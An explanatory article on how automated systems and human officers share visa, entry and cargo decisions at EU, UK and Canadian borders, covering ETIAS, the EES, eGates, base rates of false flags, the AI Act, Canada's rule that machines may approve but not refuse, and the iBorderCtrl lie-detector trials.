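# Human and machine roles in border decisions about people and cargo

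## How entry and cargo decisions are made, and where machines come in

Border control is how a state decides which people and goods may cross its border. Visa staff, immigration officers and border police deal with the people, and customs officers with the goods. Their decisions range from minor ones, such as opening a gate or waving a lorry through, to serious ones, such as refusing a visa, putting a traveller on the next plane home or seizing a cargo. Authorities now use computers at almost every stage, to store records, compare faces, score risk, sort applications and summarise files. Usually the machine does part of the work and a person signs off on the outcome, so identifying who made the decision takes some care.

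An *automated decision*, in the strict sense, is an outcome with legal or similar effect that a system produces without a person judging the case. *Decision support* is a score, summary or recommendation that a person uses in deciding. *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) uses "automated decision-making" for both, so the term covers a gate that opens by itself as well as an officer who glances at a warning on a screen.

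### A traveller's route

Suppose a nurse in Accra wants to spend three weeks with her sister in Amsterdam. She needs a visa, and a consular officer decides whether she gets one. She could lose the trip and the fee, and a refusal may count against her next time. Before the officer opens the file, software can check that the form is complete and search the EU's Visa Information System for earlier applications. It can also triage cases, sorting them into groups that get different speed, scrutiny or staff. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) describes a tool that the UK Home Office used from 2015 to 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. Officers examined applicants at some levels more closely than at others.

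Travellers from visa-exempt countries skip this stage, but many states require them to get a travel authorisation online before departure. The EU's planned version, ETIAS, had no launch date as of August 2026, according to Gulf News' *Visa-exempt travellers do not need ETIAS yet*.

The nurse gets her visa and books a flight. The airline collects two sets of data about her: the passenger name record (PNR) from her booking and the advance passenger information from check-in. It sends both to a national police office, the passenger information unit, before the flight closes. According to Yang and colleagues, the unit screens everyone on board, EU citizens included, against watchlists and risk profiles. A 2025 European Union regulation aims to have the units receive both sets together, on the ground that authorities need to process them jointly. If something matches, the system flags it as a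 hit. *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive*, a commentary on the governing law, points out that a person must then review each hit individually, by non-automated means. An analyst therefore decides whether to send the nurse's name to the border police. If it is sent, her arrival begins with questions, or with an arrest if the hit is for a warrant.

At Schiphol airport she queues for a border guard's desk. The guard uses the Entry/Exit System (EES), a database of short-stay visitors from outside the EU that replaces passport stamping. The system has been fully operational since 10 April 2026 at all of the EU's external crossing points except those of Cyprus and Ireland, according to the European Commission's *A more secure, efficient and convenient way of travelling for non-EU nationals* (2026). It holds passport details, biometric data (a facial image and fingerprints) and a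 record of each entry and exit. According to the Romanian Border Police's *The Entry/Exit System has become operational at European level* (2026), it also calculates the length of the legal stay automatically, which removes the need to count stamps.

The guard must still judge whether the nurse's account of her trip is credible, including whether she will stay where she says, can pay for it, and means to leave. No database match can settle this. The Signal's *36% of Entry Refusals Recorded in EES in Q1 2026* (2026) reports 19,985 recorded refusals for January to March 2026, 7,202 of them because travellers had not sufficiently justified the purpose and conditions of their stay. EES was still being rolled out, so the count leaves out crossings where it was not yet running.

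A Dutch passenger off the same plane can use an eGate instead. The gate checks that the passport is genuine, compares the traveller's face with the passport photograph and confirms that the traveller has the right to cross. If the biometric match fails, an officer checks the traveller manually. There is strong pressure to send more people through eGates. IamExpat's *EU border delays hit 5 hours as ETIAS scam sites spread* reports that in October 2026 European airport and airline associations complained of border queues of up to five hours, which they blamed on technical problems, too few staff and too little use of automated border control.

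If the guard has doubts about the nurse, or a flag has come up, she goes to a second-line check, a longer inspection or interview that North Americans call secondary inspection. Officers there can admit her, refuse her entry or detain her. Even if they admit her, she may have lost hours and missed a connection. Software can translate and transcribe the interview or summarise it for the file. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* includes a worked example of a system that analyses a traveller's verbal and non-verbal responses and gives the officer a "supplementary credibility indicator". Yang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that such lie and emotion detectors were at the testing stage at EU borders.

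### A container's route

For a refrigerated container of bananas shipped from Guayaquil, in Ecuador, to Antwerp, the carrier must send EU customs an advance declaration at least 24 hours before loading. The declaration names the shipper and the receiver and describes the goods and the route. Software can reject an incomplete declaration and compare its names with records of past offences. It then scores the shipment against risk rules, and customs officers look at the cases that stand out. They can forbid loading, ask the carrier for more detail or order a check on arrival. The shipper can lose a place on the vessel if the container is wrongly flagged, and dangerous cargo may go to sea if it isn't flagged.

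In Antwerp the container may go through a large X-ray scanner. An officer reads the image, sometimes with software that marks shapes that do not match the declared goods. Bananas produce a fairly even image, so a dense block among them stands out. A load of mixed household goods is much harder to read.

Most containers get no physical check. Customs software compares the import declaration with the risk result and releases the goods, often without an officer looking at the case. If officers order an inspection, they open the container and may unload it completely. The importer has to wait, which shortens the shelf life of cargo such as fruit, and often pays for the handling. If the officers find cocaine, they seize it. Seizure is a formal act that takes someone's property and may begin a criminal case, and it is based on what the officers found, regardless of the risk result.

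The procedures for people and cargo have similar steps, with data in advance, a score, a first check and a longer one. Opening a container generally shows whether the flag was right, so customs can learn from its own inspections. Immigration authorities mostly can't learn this way, because an interview seldom shows whether a visitor intends to overstay, and if the officer refuses her entry, nobody will find out whether she would have.

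### How much of the decision the machine takes

Machine involvement runs along a scale with four levels.

| The machine's part | What it means | With a traveller | With a container |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information only | The system supplies facts and a person draws the conclusion | The EES shows how many days of legal stay remain | A scanner produces an image |
| Recommendation | The system proposes an outcome, and nothing happens until a person acts | A flag proposes a second-line check | A risk score proposes opening the container |
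| Decision unless a person objects | The outcome takes effect unless someone steps in | An eGate opens while an officer supervises a row of gates | A shipment is due for release, and an officer can still place a hold |
| Decision alone | No person looks at the case | Software grants a travel authorisation when no record matches | Software clears a low-risk declaration |

One system can operate at two levels. An eGate comes close to deciding alone when it lets someone through, but when the face does not match, it only sends the traveller to an officer. The boundaries between levels also depend on what people do in practice. If the supervising officer has no time to look, "decision unless a person objects" is in effect an automated decision. A recommendation that officers always follow is nearly one too.

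Another weakness of the scale is that it describes only the last step. Palmiotto argues that legal categories built around the final decision miss most of what automated systems do in migration work, and instead sorts the systems by purpose. Some manage cases internally. After Brexit, the UK received more than 7.2 million applications from European residents who wanted to stay, and software assigned them to caseworkers by skill and experience. Other systems flag people as suspicious. Since 2019, a Home Office tool has marked couples red or green to help find sham marriages, and a red mark could lead to interviews and house visits. Others produce evidence for use in a case. An official formally makes the decision in all of these cases, so all of the systems would rank as decision support. But being marked as a suspect matters much more than being assigned to a senior caseworker, so classifying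 a tool properly requires knowing both its level on the scale and what its output leads to.

### Rare targets and wrong flags

Most of the people and goods that cross a border are harmless, so even an accurate screening tool can flag far more harmless cases than real targets. Suppose that 1,000,000 travellers arrive and 100 of them are real targets, such as people travelling on a stolen identity. The *base rate*, the share of all cases that are real targets, is 1 in 10,000. If a screening tool catches 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag 90 targets and 9,999 harmless travellers.

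- Of the 100 targets, the tool flags 90 and misses 10. The misses are *false negatives*.
- Of the 999,900 harmless travellers, it flags 1%, which is 9,999. These are *false positives*.
- It flags 10,089 people in all, and 90 of those flags are right. That is 0.89%, or about 1 in 112.

In general, if *p* is the base rate, *d* the share of targets that the tool detects and *f* the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are right is

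*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so better detection barely helps. Even a tool that caught all 100 targets would be right in only 0.99% of its flags. A lower false positive rate would help, but for half of the flags to be right, it would have to fall from one in 100 harmless travellers to about one in 11,000.

The tool can still be useful. A flagged traveller is about 89 times as likely to be a target as a traveller picked at random, and officers who question all 10,089 flagged travellers will meet 90 of the 100 targets. At ten minutes each, the interviews would take nearly 1,700 hours. Whether they are worthwhile depends on what the targets might do and how the check affects the other 9,999 people. Overall accuracy is not very informative here, because this tool is right about 99% of all travellers, while a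 tool that never flagged anybody would be right about 99.99%.

Real base rates can be even lower. WAM's *EU border system records more than 94,000 entry refusals* (2026), published in December, reports more than 260 million entries and exits in the EES since October 2025 and over 2,000 people identified as threats to internal security, or roughly one for every 130,000 crossings. The comparison is loose because one person can make several crossings and the figure includes only threats that somebody noticed. At that rate, the tool in the example would be right in about 7 of every 10,000 flags.

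Screening of airline data appears to do much better than this. A letter on the PNR rules from the EDPB, the board of the EU's data protection authorities, cites Commission statistics for 2019. Automated processing picked out 0.59% of passengers for further examination, and the units passed 0.11% on to the competent authorities, so human review removed about four in five of those flagged. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, a digital rights group's critique of a court ruling on the same law, gives a similar proportion of false matches, five in six. The rate is probably better partly because many hits are matches with the record of a particular wanted person, which is easier than predicting who is dangerous.

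It also takes much less to pass on a name than to find a real target. For Germany, heise online's *BKA* (the initials of the federal criminal police) reports a search of 548 million passenger records that led to 89,982 referrals and 1,525 arrests. Fewer than 2% of the referrals ended in an arrest. That somewhat understates the yield, since some police alerts ask only for a discreet check, but the figures hardly suggest that most flagged passengers were dangerous.

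The same formula explains why a tool that does badly on travellers in general may do well on a narrower group. If the base rate is 1 in 100, as it might be for containers on a known smuggling route, nearly half of the same tool's flags are right.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses and classes others as *high-risk*, which means that an authority may use them, subject to duties on risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping and human oversight (arrangements by which people can understand, correct, override or stop a system). eu-LISA (2024), the agency that runs the EU's large border databases, lists four high-risk border uses: lie detectors and similar tools; assessment of the risk that a person poses; examination of asylum, visa and residence applications; and detection or identification of people, other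 than the verification of travel documents. The Commission reads the list as excluding software that flags only a vehicle, for a technical inspection. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone them to 2 December 2027. A high-risk system already in service by then comes under the Act only once its design changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For AI components of the EU's large databases, Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives a date of 31 December 2030, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* applies that date to components in use before 2 August 2027. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex X* includes the Schengen Information System, which holds the alerts that a border guard searches,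 among these databases.

### Five views of who should decide

The AI Act regulates how authorities use such systems but largely leaves open which decisions people should keep. There are five competing views on that question.

- Machines may approve but only people may refuse, so that software can grant a request by itself and must pass every possible refusal to an officer (approval-only automation).
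- A person must decide every case about a person, approvals included.
- Machines should decide more than they do now, refusals included, wherever they judge better than officers.
- Institutions should do the overseeing, because a lone reviewer with a screen and a queue is a poor safeguard against a system's errors.
- Cargo can be released and selected for inspection mainly by machine, whatever the right answer for travellers may be.

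## The view that machines may approve but only people may refuse

Canada's immigration department automates approvals but not refusals, and the EU has a similar rule in its law on ETIAS, its planned travel authorisation. Similarly, an eGate can open but cannot turn anybody away. Defenders of the rule think wrong refusals do a different and worse kind of damage than wrong approvals, so an authority may let a machine make approvals, despite the risk of error, but should leave refusals to its officers.

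### The argument from unequal harms

A wrong refusal harms an identifiable person, such as the nurse from Accra, while a wrong approval often harms nobody. Many visitors whom a stricter officer would have refused presumably go home on time, and if one of them poses a problem, the authorities usually have another chance to notice it through the airline data, the border guard's questions or the EES record. A travel authorisation is an especially limited approval, because the border police still check the holder's passport and other entry conditions, as Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju* tells Serbian travellers.

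Officers' time matters too. Most applications from ordinary tourists are easy, and an officer who spends the day confirming this has less time for harder files, such as one with a puzzling bank statement. *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), says the overall goal of the department's tools is for machines to handle the most straightforward cases and officers to handle the complex ones.

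An authority can also learn from its approvals. If a machine approves a visitor who then overstays, staff can tighten the rule that let her through. Wrong refusals seldom come to light this way, whether an officer or a machine makes them. But officers differ from one another and write down their reasons, so a colleague or a court has some chance of noticing a bad habit, whereas a machine would repeat the same mistake on every similar file.

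A little arithmetic shows how far these reasons go. Let *q* be the probability that an application ought to fail, *A* the harm of a wrong approval, *R* the harm of a wrong refusal, and *c* the cost of sending the file to an officer, including the applicant's wait. Assume for now that officers always get it right. On average, approving by machine costs *qA*, refusing by machine costs (1 − *q*)*R*, and referring the file costs *c*. To keep the cost down, the machine should

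- approve when *q* is below *c*/*A*,
- refuse when *q* is above 1 − *c*/*R*,
- refer everything in between.

Suppose a wrong approval is 50 times as costly as a referral and a wrong refusal 200 times as costly. The machine should then approve when *q* is under 2% and refuse only when it is over 99.5%. If later checks halve the expected damage from wrong approvals, *A* falls to 25 and the machine can approve up to 4%. (For a terrorist, *A* is enormous, which is why it can make sense to question people whose flags are right less than 1% of the time.)

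The chance of catching mistakes later supports more machine approvals, and the harm to a refused applicant supports fewer machine refusals. But however large that harm is, the formula never entirely rules out machine refusals. Officers also make mistakes, which weakens the case for referring applicants to them and increases the share of cases the machine should decide, through both approvals and refusals.

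Requiring 99.5% certainty for a machine refusal would in practice rule out refusals based on risk scores, since no tool that predicts rare behaviour comes near that certainty about an individual. A fingerprint match with a recorded entry ban might reach it. An absolute ban on machine refusals therefore needs a premise beyond the comparison of harms. One respectable example is that the state owes a human judgement to everyone it turns away.

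### ETIAS

A teacher in São Paulo needs no visa for a fortnight in Lisbon, but once ETIAS starts she will need an authorisation. According to Mondo's *ETIAS mijenja putovanja u EU*, she will have to give her identity and passport details, education, job and travel plans on the form, along with any criminal convictions, time spent in conflict areas and orders to leave a country. Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), her application then takes the following course.

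1. The ETIAS Central System compares her data with other EU databases, with Europol and Interpol data, with a special ETIAS watchlist and with a set of "specific risk indicators", which are profiles of applicants who supposedly pose a higher risk. If nothing matches and she has answered no to the background questions, the system issues the authorisation automatically. No person sees the file.
2. If there is a hit, the file goes to the ETIAS Central Unit, a team at the EU's border agency, Frontex. Its staff have 12 hours to check whether her data really correspond to whatever triggered the hit. If they don't, and there is no other hit, the staff delete the false hit and the system issues the authorisation.
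3. If the data do correspond, or doubt remains about who she is, the file goes to the ETIAS National Unit of one member state. That is generally the state that supplied the data behind the hit, or, if no state did, the one where she means to stay first. A yes to a background question, with no other hit, sends the file straight to a National Unit.
4. The National Unit issues or refuses the authorisation. It may first ask her for more information, which she has 10 days to supply, and as a last resort it may invite her to an interview.

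Neither the software nor the Central Unit can refuse anyone in this procedure. The Central Unit's staff can only clear a hit or pass it on. For hits on the risk indicators, the European Parliament and Council added an express ban on automatic decisions. A National Unit may "in no circumstances" make one and must assess the risk individually. The staff member who assesses the risk records the result and the reasons, whether the decision is to approve or refuse.

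The National Unit must refuse without further assessment, though, if the passport appears in the Schengen Information System as lost, stolen or invalidated, or if the applicant herself appears there under an alert refusing her entry. (If she is a relative of an EU citizen, the unit has to find out why the alert exists and disregard it if the reason was a risk of illegal immigration.) A person signs these refusals after staff have checked that the record isn't a namesake's. That check is useful, but once the match is confirmed, the outcome is as fixed as if a machine had produced it. So "only people may refuse" can be true of a system in which nobody weighs the case. These are also the hits where *q* is closest to 1.

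The regulation also supports the claim that authorities can deal with a doubtful approval later. A National Unit can grant an authorisation when doubt remains, or limit it to the territory of certain states. It can also grant one to somebody whom a member state wants arrested, presumably so that police can make the arrest on arrival. Authorities can annul or revoke an authorisation after issuing it.

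Under another provision, Europol and the member states are to have a tool for estimating, before they add data to the watchlist, how many more applications the new entries would send to manual processing. The legislators evidently expected the share of travellers who get an instant answer to depend on how freely the authorities add to the list.

No real applicant has yet gone through this process, because ETIAS, which was due to start in the last quarter of 2026, has been delayed. Price (2026), in *Travelers Get a Reprieve as Europe Pushes Back Its ETIAS Entry Requirement*, reported in July that eu-LISA had conceded that a 2026 launch was not feasible. Federalna's *EU odgađa uvođenje sistema za prethodno odobravanje putovanja zbog haosa na granicama* (2026), which retells a Financial Times story, links the delay to the troubled start of the EES and quotes an insider on remaining problems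 with ETIAS's own information system. Kurir reports that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told member states in October that ETIAS would launch in 2027. At the end of November, however, there was still no official date, according to Новини.LIVE's *Дозвіл на перетин кордону* (2026).

National officials disagree about the timing. Poland expects a start between April and June 2027, according to Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe*. A Croatian border official quoted by Mondo thinks autumn or the end of the year is more realistic, because the €20 fee is difficult to collect from abroad. After the launch, applying will be voluntary for six months, and then there will be a grace period for first trips, according to УНІАН's *ЄС досі не визначився з датою запуску системи платного в'їзду ETIAS* (2026). So it will be some time before anyone knows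 how many travellers get a hit or whether 12 hours is enough to check a hit properly.

### Canada

Canada has run its version for years. Its officers ask two main questions about an applicant. Eligibility is whether she meets the requirements of the scheme she has applied to. Admissibility is whether something else, such as a criminal record or a security concern, bars her from the country. Canada uses machines mostly for eligibility.

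IRCC illustrates this with the visitor record, a document that lets someone already in Canada stay longer. A tool first separates routine applications from complex ones, which go to an officer for a full review. For routine applications, the tool approves eligibility. An officer then does the security and criminal checks and makes the final decision, and can overturn the tool's approval. The tool never refuses an application or recommends refusing it, and officers approve most of the applications it leaves to them.

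The tool uses a set of rules to identify routine applications. Officers wrote some of the rules, and machine learning produced others from the department's old files by estimating how likely an officer would be to approve a similar application. IRCC's lawyers, policy staff, data analysts and migration officers review the rules before use. The rules take an if-then form that reviewers can read, and the system cannot adopt new ones by itself.

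IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists similar tools for overseas visitor visas, permanent residence for spouses and partners, and several kinds of work permit. For privately sponsored refugees, the tool approves only the sponsor's part of the application, and officers examine the refugee's part.

In two schemes, software goes further and gives some applications final approval, including on admissibility. One is the eTA, Canada's counterpart to ETIAS, and the other is a temporary emergency travel scheme for Ukrainians. Officers wrote all the rules for both, so IRCC lets machine-learned rules settle part of a case but not a whole one, which seems a sensible limit. It is less reassuring that the department never had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for the eTA software, because it built the software before the requirement existed. The assessment is the government's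 standard questionnaire on the risks of such tools.

IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a February briefing note that prepares the minister for questions in Parliament, describes the department's AI strategy as formalising its existing approach. None of the department's automated systems can refuse an application or recommend a refusal to an officer. Staff may not use generative AI tools such as ChatGPT to support decisions on applications. The note's suggested answer for the minister is that trained officers make all refusals and "remain accountable for outcomes".

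AI does play a role in Canadian immigration decisions, though that answer could suggest otherwise. An approval of eligibility is a decision, and by the department's own account, tools with machine-learned rules make such approvals. The department can fairly claim that no machine refuses anyone. But the briefing note adds confusion by stating that IRCC does not use "intelligent automation", which it defines as automation that leverages AI for learning and decision-making. The statements are consistent only if that definition is read narrowly, so that it excludes tools whose learning ends before they go into service and whose rules are fixed by staff.

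Machines have some influence even on refusals. Since 2023 IRCC has used an Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, which looks for patterns in cases where officers have confirmed fraud or other misuse. The department uses those patterns to select new applications for further verification. According to IRCC, the tool's results do not go directly to the officers who decide, it puts no red flags on files, and a two-step process involving a person guards against refusals based only on a flag. These are good precautions, but the tool still helps choose whose documents get an extra check, and an extra check makes it more likely that a problem will be found.

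The ban on machine refusals also looks easier to change in Canada than in the EU. As officials describe it, Canada's immigration statute allows automated systems to make "a decision or determination", without limiting them to approvals. If so, the ban is the department's own policy, which it could change without asking Parliament. In the EU, legislators would have to amend the ETIAS regulation.

### The eGate

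An eGate decides only whether to let a traveller through or send her to an officer, who looks at the same face and passport. It opens if the face-match score passes a threshold and the other checks are clear. A traveller whom the gate wrongly rejects usually loses a few minutes and gets no refusal on her record.

Wrong approvals are the bigger worry at a gate. An impostor who gets through has passed the last check on the route and, inside the Schengen area, may travel through several countries without meeting another. The assumption that somebody will catch the mistake later is weak here, though it is quite strong for a travel authorisation. In the formula, *A* is high and *c* is very low, and both are reasons to set a demanding threshold and accept more referrals. A long queue is a reason to relax the threshold, because each referral then adds to the wait at the officers' desks.

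### What wrong approvals cost

The obvious objection to the rule is that it treats wrong approvals too lightly. A person attacked by a wrongly admitted offender, or a worker brought in by a trafficker on a valid authorisation, suffers as much as a wrongly refused tourist and probably more. Nobody could have named these victims on the day of the decision, but their injuries are just as serious. Defenders of the rule do better to argue from the state's role in the harm. An authority that refuses the nurse harms her directly, so it owes her more care than a comparison of total harm would suggest.

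Some wrong approvals are also hard to reverse. An ETIAS authorisation will generally last three years, according to Donmez (2026), so one mistake can cover many trips, although a border guard sees the traveller on each of them. Permanent residence is far harder to take back, and Canada still has an officer make the final decision on it. Approval is also not always the safer choice, because it can harm someone other than the applicant. If the sponsorship tool wrongly approves a private group that cannot support a refugee, the refugee may arrive to find that no rent has been paid.

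Machines also repeat their errors. An officer who misses a forged letter lets in one applicant, but a faulty rule approves every file that fits it, so people who want to cheat have a strong incentive to work out what the rule accepts. IRCC keeps its rules secret partly for this reason, so honest applicants can't see them either.

The best reply is to test the approvals. An authority can send a random sample of routine files through full review, without telling the officers what the tool concluded, and compare the results. IRCC says it routinely checks whether its tools' results are consistent with full human review, but it gives no rate of wrong approvals with that statement. Consistency is also a limited test, because officers and a tool trained on their past decisions may miss the same problems. An authority would learn more by following approved applicants and counting how many later overstay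 or turn out to have used false documents.

None of this supports letting machines refuse. Under the formula, the more harmful a wrong approval is, the lower the risk must be for a machine to approve, so the authority should automate fewer approvals and send more files to officers. Canada does roughly this by separating eligibility from admissibility and automating the eligibility part of the case, where a mistake is less likely to be dangerous.

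### Losing the fast route

Sending more files to officers can also harm travellers. Price gives the expected ETIAS processing time as minutes for most applicants, but up to 4, 14 or 30 days for others. If the teacher from São Paulo is flying to a funeral on Friday, an authorisation that arrives the following week is no use to her. The delay has the same effect as a refusal, but because nobody decided to refuse her, she is given no reasons and has nothing to appeal. She may also have done nothing to cause the delay. openDemocracy's *Travel authorization in the EU* warns that the personal data behind the automated checks may be inaccurate, and critics also object to the risk indicators.

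The slow route may also change how officers see the people in it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applications should be refused. An officer who handles all of them meets one bad application in ten. If a tool approves 600 of the good ones, the remaining 400 include the same 100 bad ones, or one in four. Most of the remaining applications are still good, as IRCC says is the case in Canada, but the officer has more reason to suspect each one, and she knows that a tool did not approve it. IRCC takes this danger seriously enough to train its officers that the absence of an automatic approval does not mean they should refuse, but the training doesn't show that the danger has gone.

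Defenders can answer that everybody was in the slow queue before. Abolishing the fast route would make the applicants who now use it wait without helping the others. It might well hurt the others, because officers would have to go back to reading easy files. This is a strong answer if the hours saved go to the harder cases, but they may not. The Canadian briefing note mentions staffing reductions at the department, which officials say are not linked to AI tools. Whatever the cause, automation doesn't help an applicant with a complex file if the officer who would have had more time for her has left.

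It also matters whether people can choose. Legit.ng's *EU to Launch Free Digital Travel App to Speed Up Border Checks* (2026) reports a provisional EU deal of 1 December on an app that would let travellers submit passport data for verification before they reach the border. Travellers could choose to keep using the existing procedure. Someone who turns down a faster check has much less reason to complain than someone whom a system excludes from it without telling them.

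A rule that only people may refuse does not regulate referrals. An authority that takes unequal harms seriously has to treat a referral as an action that affects the applicant, set a time limit for it, and keep some record of who gets referred and why. The EU has gone further than Canada on time limits, giving the ETIAS Central Unit 12 hours for its check. Canada has been more careful about what officers see, at least with its fraud tool, whose results it withholds from the people deciding the case. In ETIAS, the National Unit's staff will see every hit when they assess the applicant.

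## The view that a person must decide every case about a person

A rule that only a person may issue refusals still lets software choose who is approved quickly and who is questioned. Some rights groups and legal scholars also object to this. They mostly criticize particular systems and seldom propose a complete rule, but their arguments together support requiring an official to decide every case about a person, including approvals, and requiring authorities to stop using some tools altogether, even as aids to that official.

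### Dignity and the right to be heard

Before an authority decides against someone, it must normally let her give her side, which lawyers call the right to be heard. A hearing can improve the decision, but defenders of this view think it also has value in itself, because the state treats the applicant as someone who can give reasons. A current language model could ask the nurse from Accra sensible follow-up questions and change its recommendation in response to her answers, so the argument can't depend on machines being rigid. Defenders must instead argue that the state owes her a hearing before a person who has the power to decide and is accountable for using it.

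Rinaldi and Teo (2025), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Border and Migration Control*, say that most scholarship, including work by the digital rights group Access Now and the migration scholar Petra Molnar, concentrates on privacy, discrimination and data protection. They argue that migrants also lose power over their own cases and get weaker protection than EU citizens, although human dignity is supposed to belong to everyone equally. They object to systems that attribute intentions to travellers, because people should be free to think without officials scrutinising their minds.

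Border guards also look into intentions. The guard at Schiphol wants to know whether the nurse means to go home. But he judges what she says and shows him, so she can correct a misunderstanding, which she couldn't do with a system that judges small movements of her face.

These arguments are more convincing for refusals than for approvals, since people who get a visa don't object to the lack of a hearing. To cover approvals, defenders must add that software can find the easy applications only by assessing all of them, so it has also judged the people whose files it passes to an officer.

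### Credibility and fear of persecution

Someone who asks for asylum must generally show a well-founded fear of persecution. She may have no documents, and she may tell her story out of order or leave out the worst of it. The officer has to decide whether to believe her and what would probably happen if she went back.

Asylum decisions are particularly difficult for machines because a tool learns from cases with known answers. When a visitor overstays, authorities learn that the visa was a mistake, but they rarely find out whether a refugee they protected would have been harmed at home. Developers can train a tool on officers' past decisions instead, but those officers may have misjudged the danger. The same worry applies to tools that supply only part of the judgement, such as those that summarise interviews for UK asylum staff or estimate a young person's age.

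These reasons do not justify having a person check whether a form is complete. The argument also assumes that officers have the time and training to judge well. Before the AI Act passed, Chatham House, a London policy institute, observed that many national asylum systems are short of both, and that officers may face political pressure.

### People without a vote

Most of the people whom border tools affect can't vote in the country that uses them, so they can't punish its government for a bad tool the way voters can for a bad tax system. In *Borderline decisions?*, a critique of automated lie detection, Minkin and Brandner (2024) borrow the term "Not Me group" from research on police AI to describe people who support such tools for their own safety as long as the police use them on somebody else's data. Minkin and Brandner think many EU citizens may feel this way about systems that examine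 only foreigners.

The courts might make up for the missing votes, but Chatham House lists obstacles there too, including language, lack of money and limited access to a country's justice system. In *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for the UK campaign group Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) argues that individuals should not have to spot and challenge harmful systems themselves. He proposes human rights assessments before deployment, separate authorisation for each use, and expiry dates for systems that pose a high risk to rights. These proposals concern British public services in general. They would make bad tools harder to introduce, but they don't require a person to decide every case.

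An American example from Chatham House gives a better reason to want a person to decide. Since 2013, US immigration enforcement has used a computerised risk assessment to help decide whom to detain before a hearing. Researchers found that officials had adjusted its variables and weightings to suit current policy, until the tool in effect could no longer recommend release. Changing a weighting involves far fewer people than ordering officers to be harsher, and some officers given such an order may object or talk to a journalist.

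### Past decisions as training data

Ibsais (2025), in *AI at the Borders*, argues that asylum systems designed to mirror human judgement may turn existing prejudice into a fixed procedure. Suppose applicants of two nationalities have equally good cases, but officers have approved 80% of one group and 60% of the other. A model trained to predict officers' decisions will predict a lower chance of approval for the second group. Deleting nationality from the data may not help, because birthplace, language and travel route carry much of the same information. The usual test, which compares the model's predictions with other past decisions, will not expose the problem because those decisions contain the same bias.

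But if people decided every case, the officers who made those decisions would go on making them. The argument therefore shows that a tool trained on their files would not make decisions fairer and may spread one office's habits to every office, but it doesn't show that people are fairer than the tool. It applies to tools that learn from old cases, as some of Canada's do, and hardly at all to a check against a list of stolen passports.

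### iBorderCtrl

Lie detection is the opponents' best case because all of these arguments apply to it. They usually cite iBorderCtrl, a research project that ran from September 2016 to August 2019 with €4.5 million of EU money. Its aims included faster crossings and fewer subjective errors by officers, according to *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, the project's summary in CORDIS, the EU's research database.

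1. At home, the traveller would upload her passport and trip details and answer questions from an animated border guard while a webcam filmed her.
2. Software would score her answers for signs of deception and combine the result with other data into a risk score.
3. At the border, a guard would scan her QR code, check her identity and see the score.
4. Low-risk travellers would get a short check and others a longer one. The guard would make the final decision.

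*Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) describes the lie detector. The software divides the video into one-second pieces and records 38 features of each, such as the state of the eyes and the angle of the face. A neural network scores each piece from −1 (truthful) to +1 (deceptive), and the software averages the scores for each answer. In the first version, an average of 0.05 or more counted as deceptive, −0.05 or less counted as truthful, and anything in between was left unclassified. The network learned patterns from examples, without the developers specifying which movements indicate a lie.

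The examples came from 32 volunteers, who each packed a suitcase and answered 13 questions. Fifteen told the truth. The other 17 had false identities and a forbidden item in the suitcase, such as soap powder standing in for drugs. The researchers trained the network on 30 people and tested it on the remaining two, one liar and one truth-teller, and did this nine times with randomly chosen pairs. On average, the network was right 74% of the time for liars and 76% for truth-tellers. Its accuracy reached nearly 97% when it had been trained on other parts of the same people's interviews, so it had evidently learned a lot that was specific to those individuals.

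Accuracy also varied widely around these averages. For one liar the network was right only 10% of the time, and for others 100%. Each run tested a single liar, so these figures must be shares of one person's answers or video, which makes them an unreliable guide to how many travellers the tool would judge correctly. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019), in *The politics of deceptive borders*, criticise the tiny sample but then work out what would follow if the averages were accurate. If 50 of 1,000 travellers lied, the tool would catch about 37 of them and wrongly flag 232 honest people, so about one flag in seven would be right.

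O'Shea and colleagues called this initial work and wanted more data, and results from a small 2018 network are weak evidence of what a current model could do with the same video. But a better model would still need a reliable sign of lying. *iBorderCtrl*, a profile of the project by the research group AlgorithmWatch, quotes the psychologists Kristina Suchotzki and Matthias Gamer, who wrote in 2024 that decades of research had not found one. The developers' account links deceptive behaviour to stress and mental effort, but an asylum seeker who truthfully describes torture in her second language will probably show a lot of both.

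### The trials and the court case

The project tested the system in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. CORDIS mentions two phases and "promising results" but gives no figures, not even the number of participants. Johansson (2020), replying for the European Commission in *Parliamentary question*, relayed the project's statement that the trials had involved only its own staff.

That is hard to reconcile with The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019), whose reporter took the test before crossing from Serbia into Hungary. She answered honestly, but the system marked four of her 16 answers as false and suggested further checks, which the Hungarian police did not carry out. She saw her result only after formally requesting her data. A single case can't establish an error rate, but the project has published no better evidence from the trials. According to Patrick Breyer's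 *iBorderCtrl*, the Commission admitted that the project never evaluated the system's error rate, the share of people it classed as possible liars, or differences between groups.

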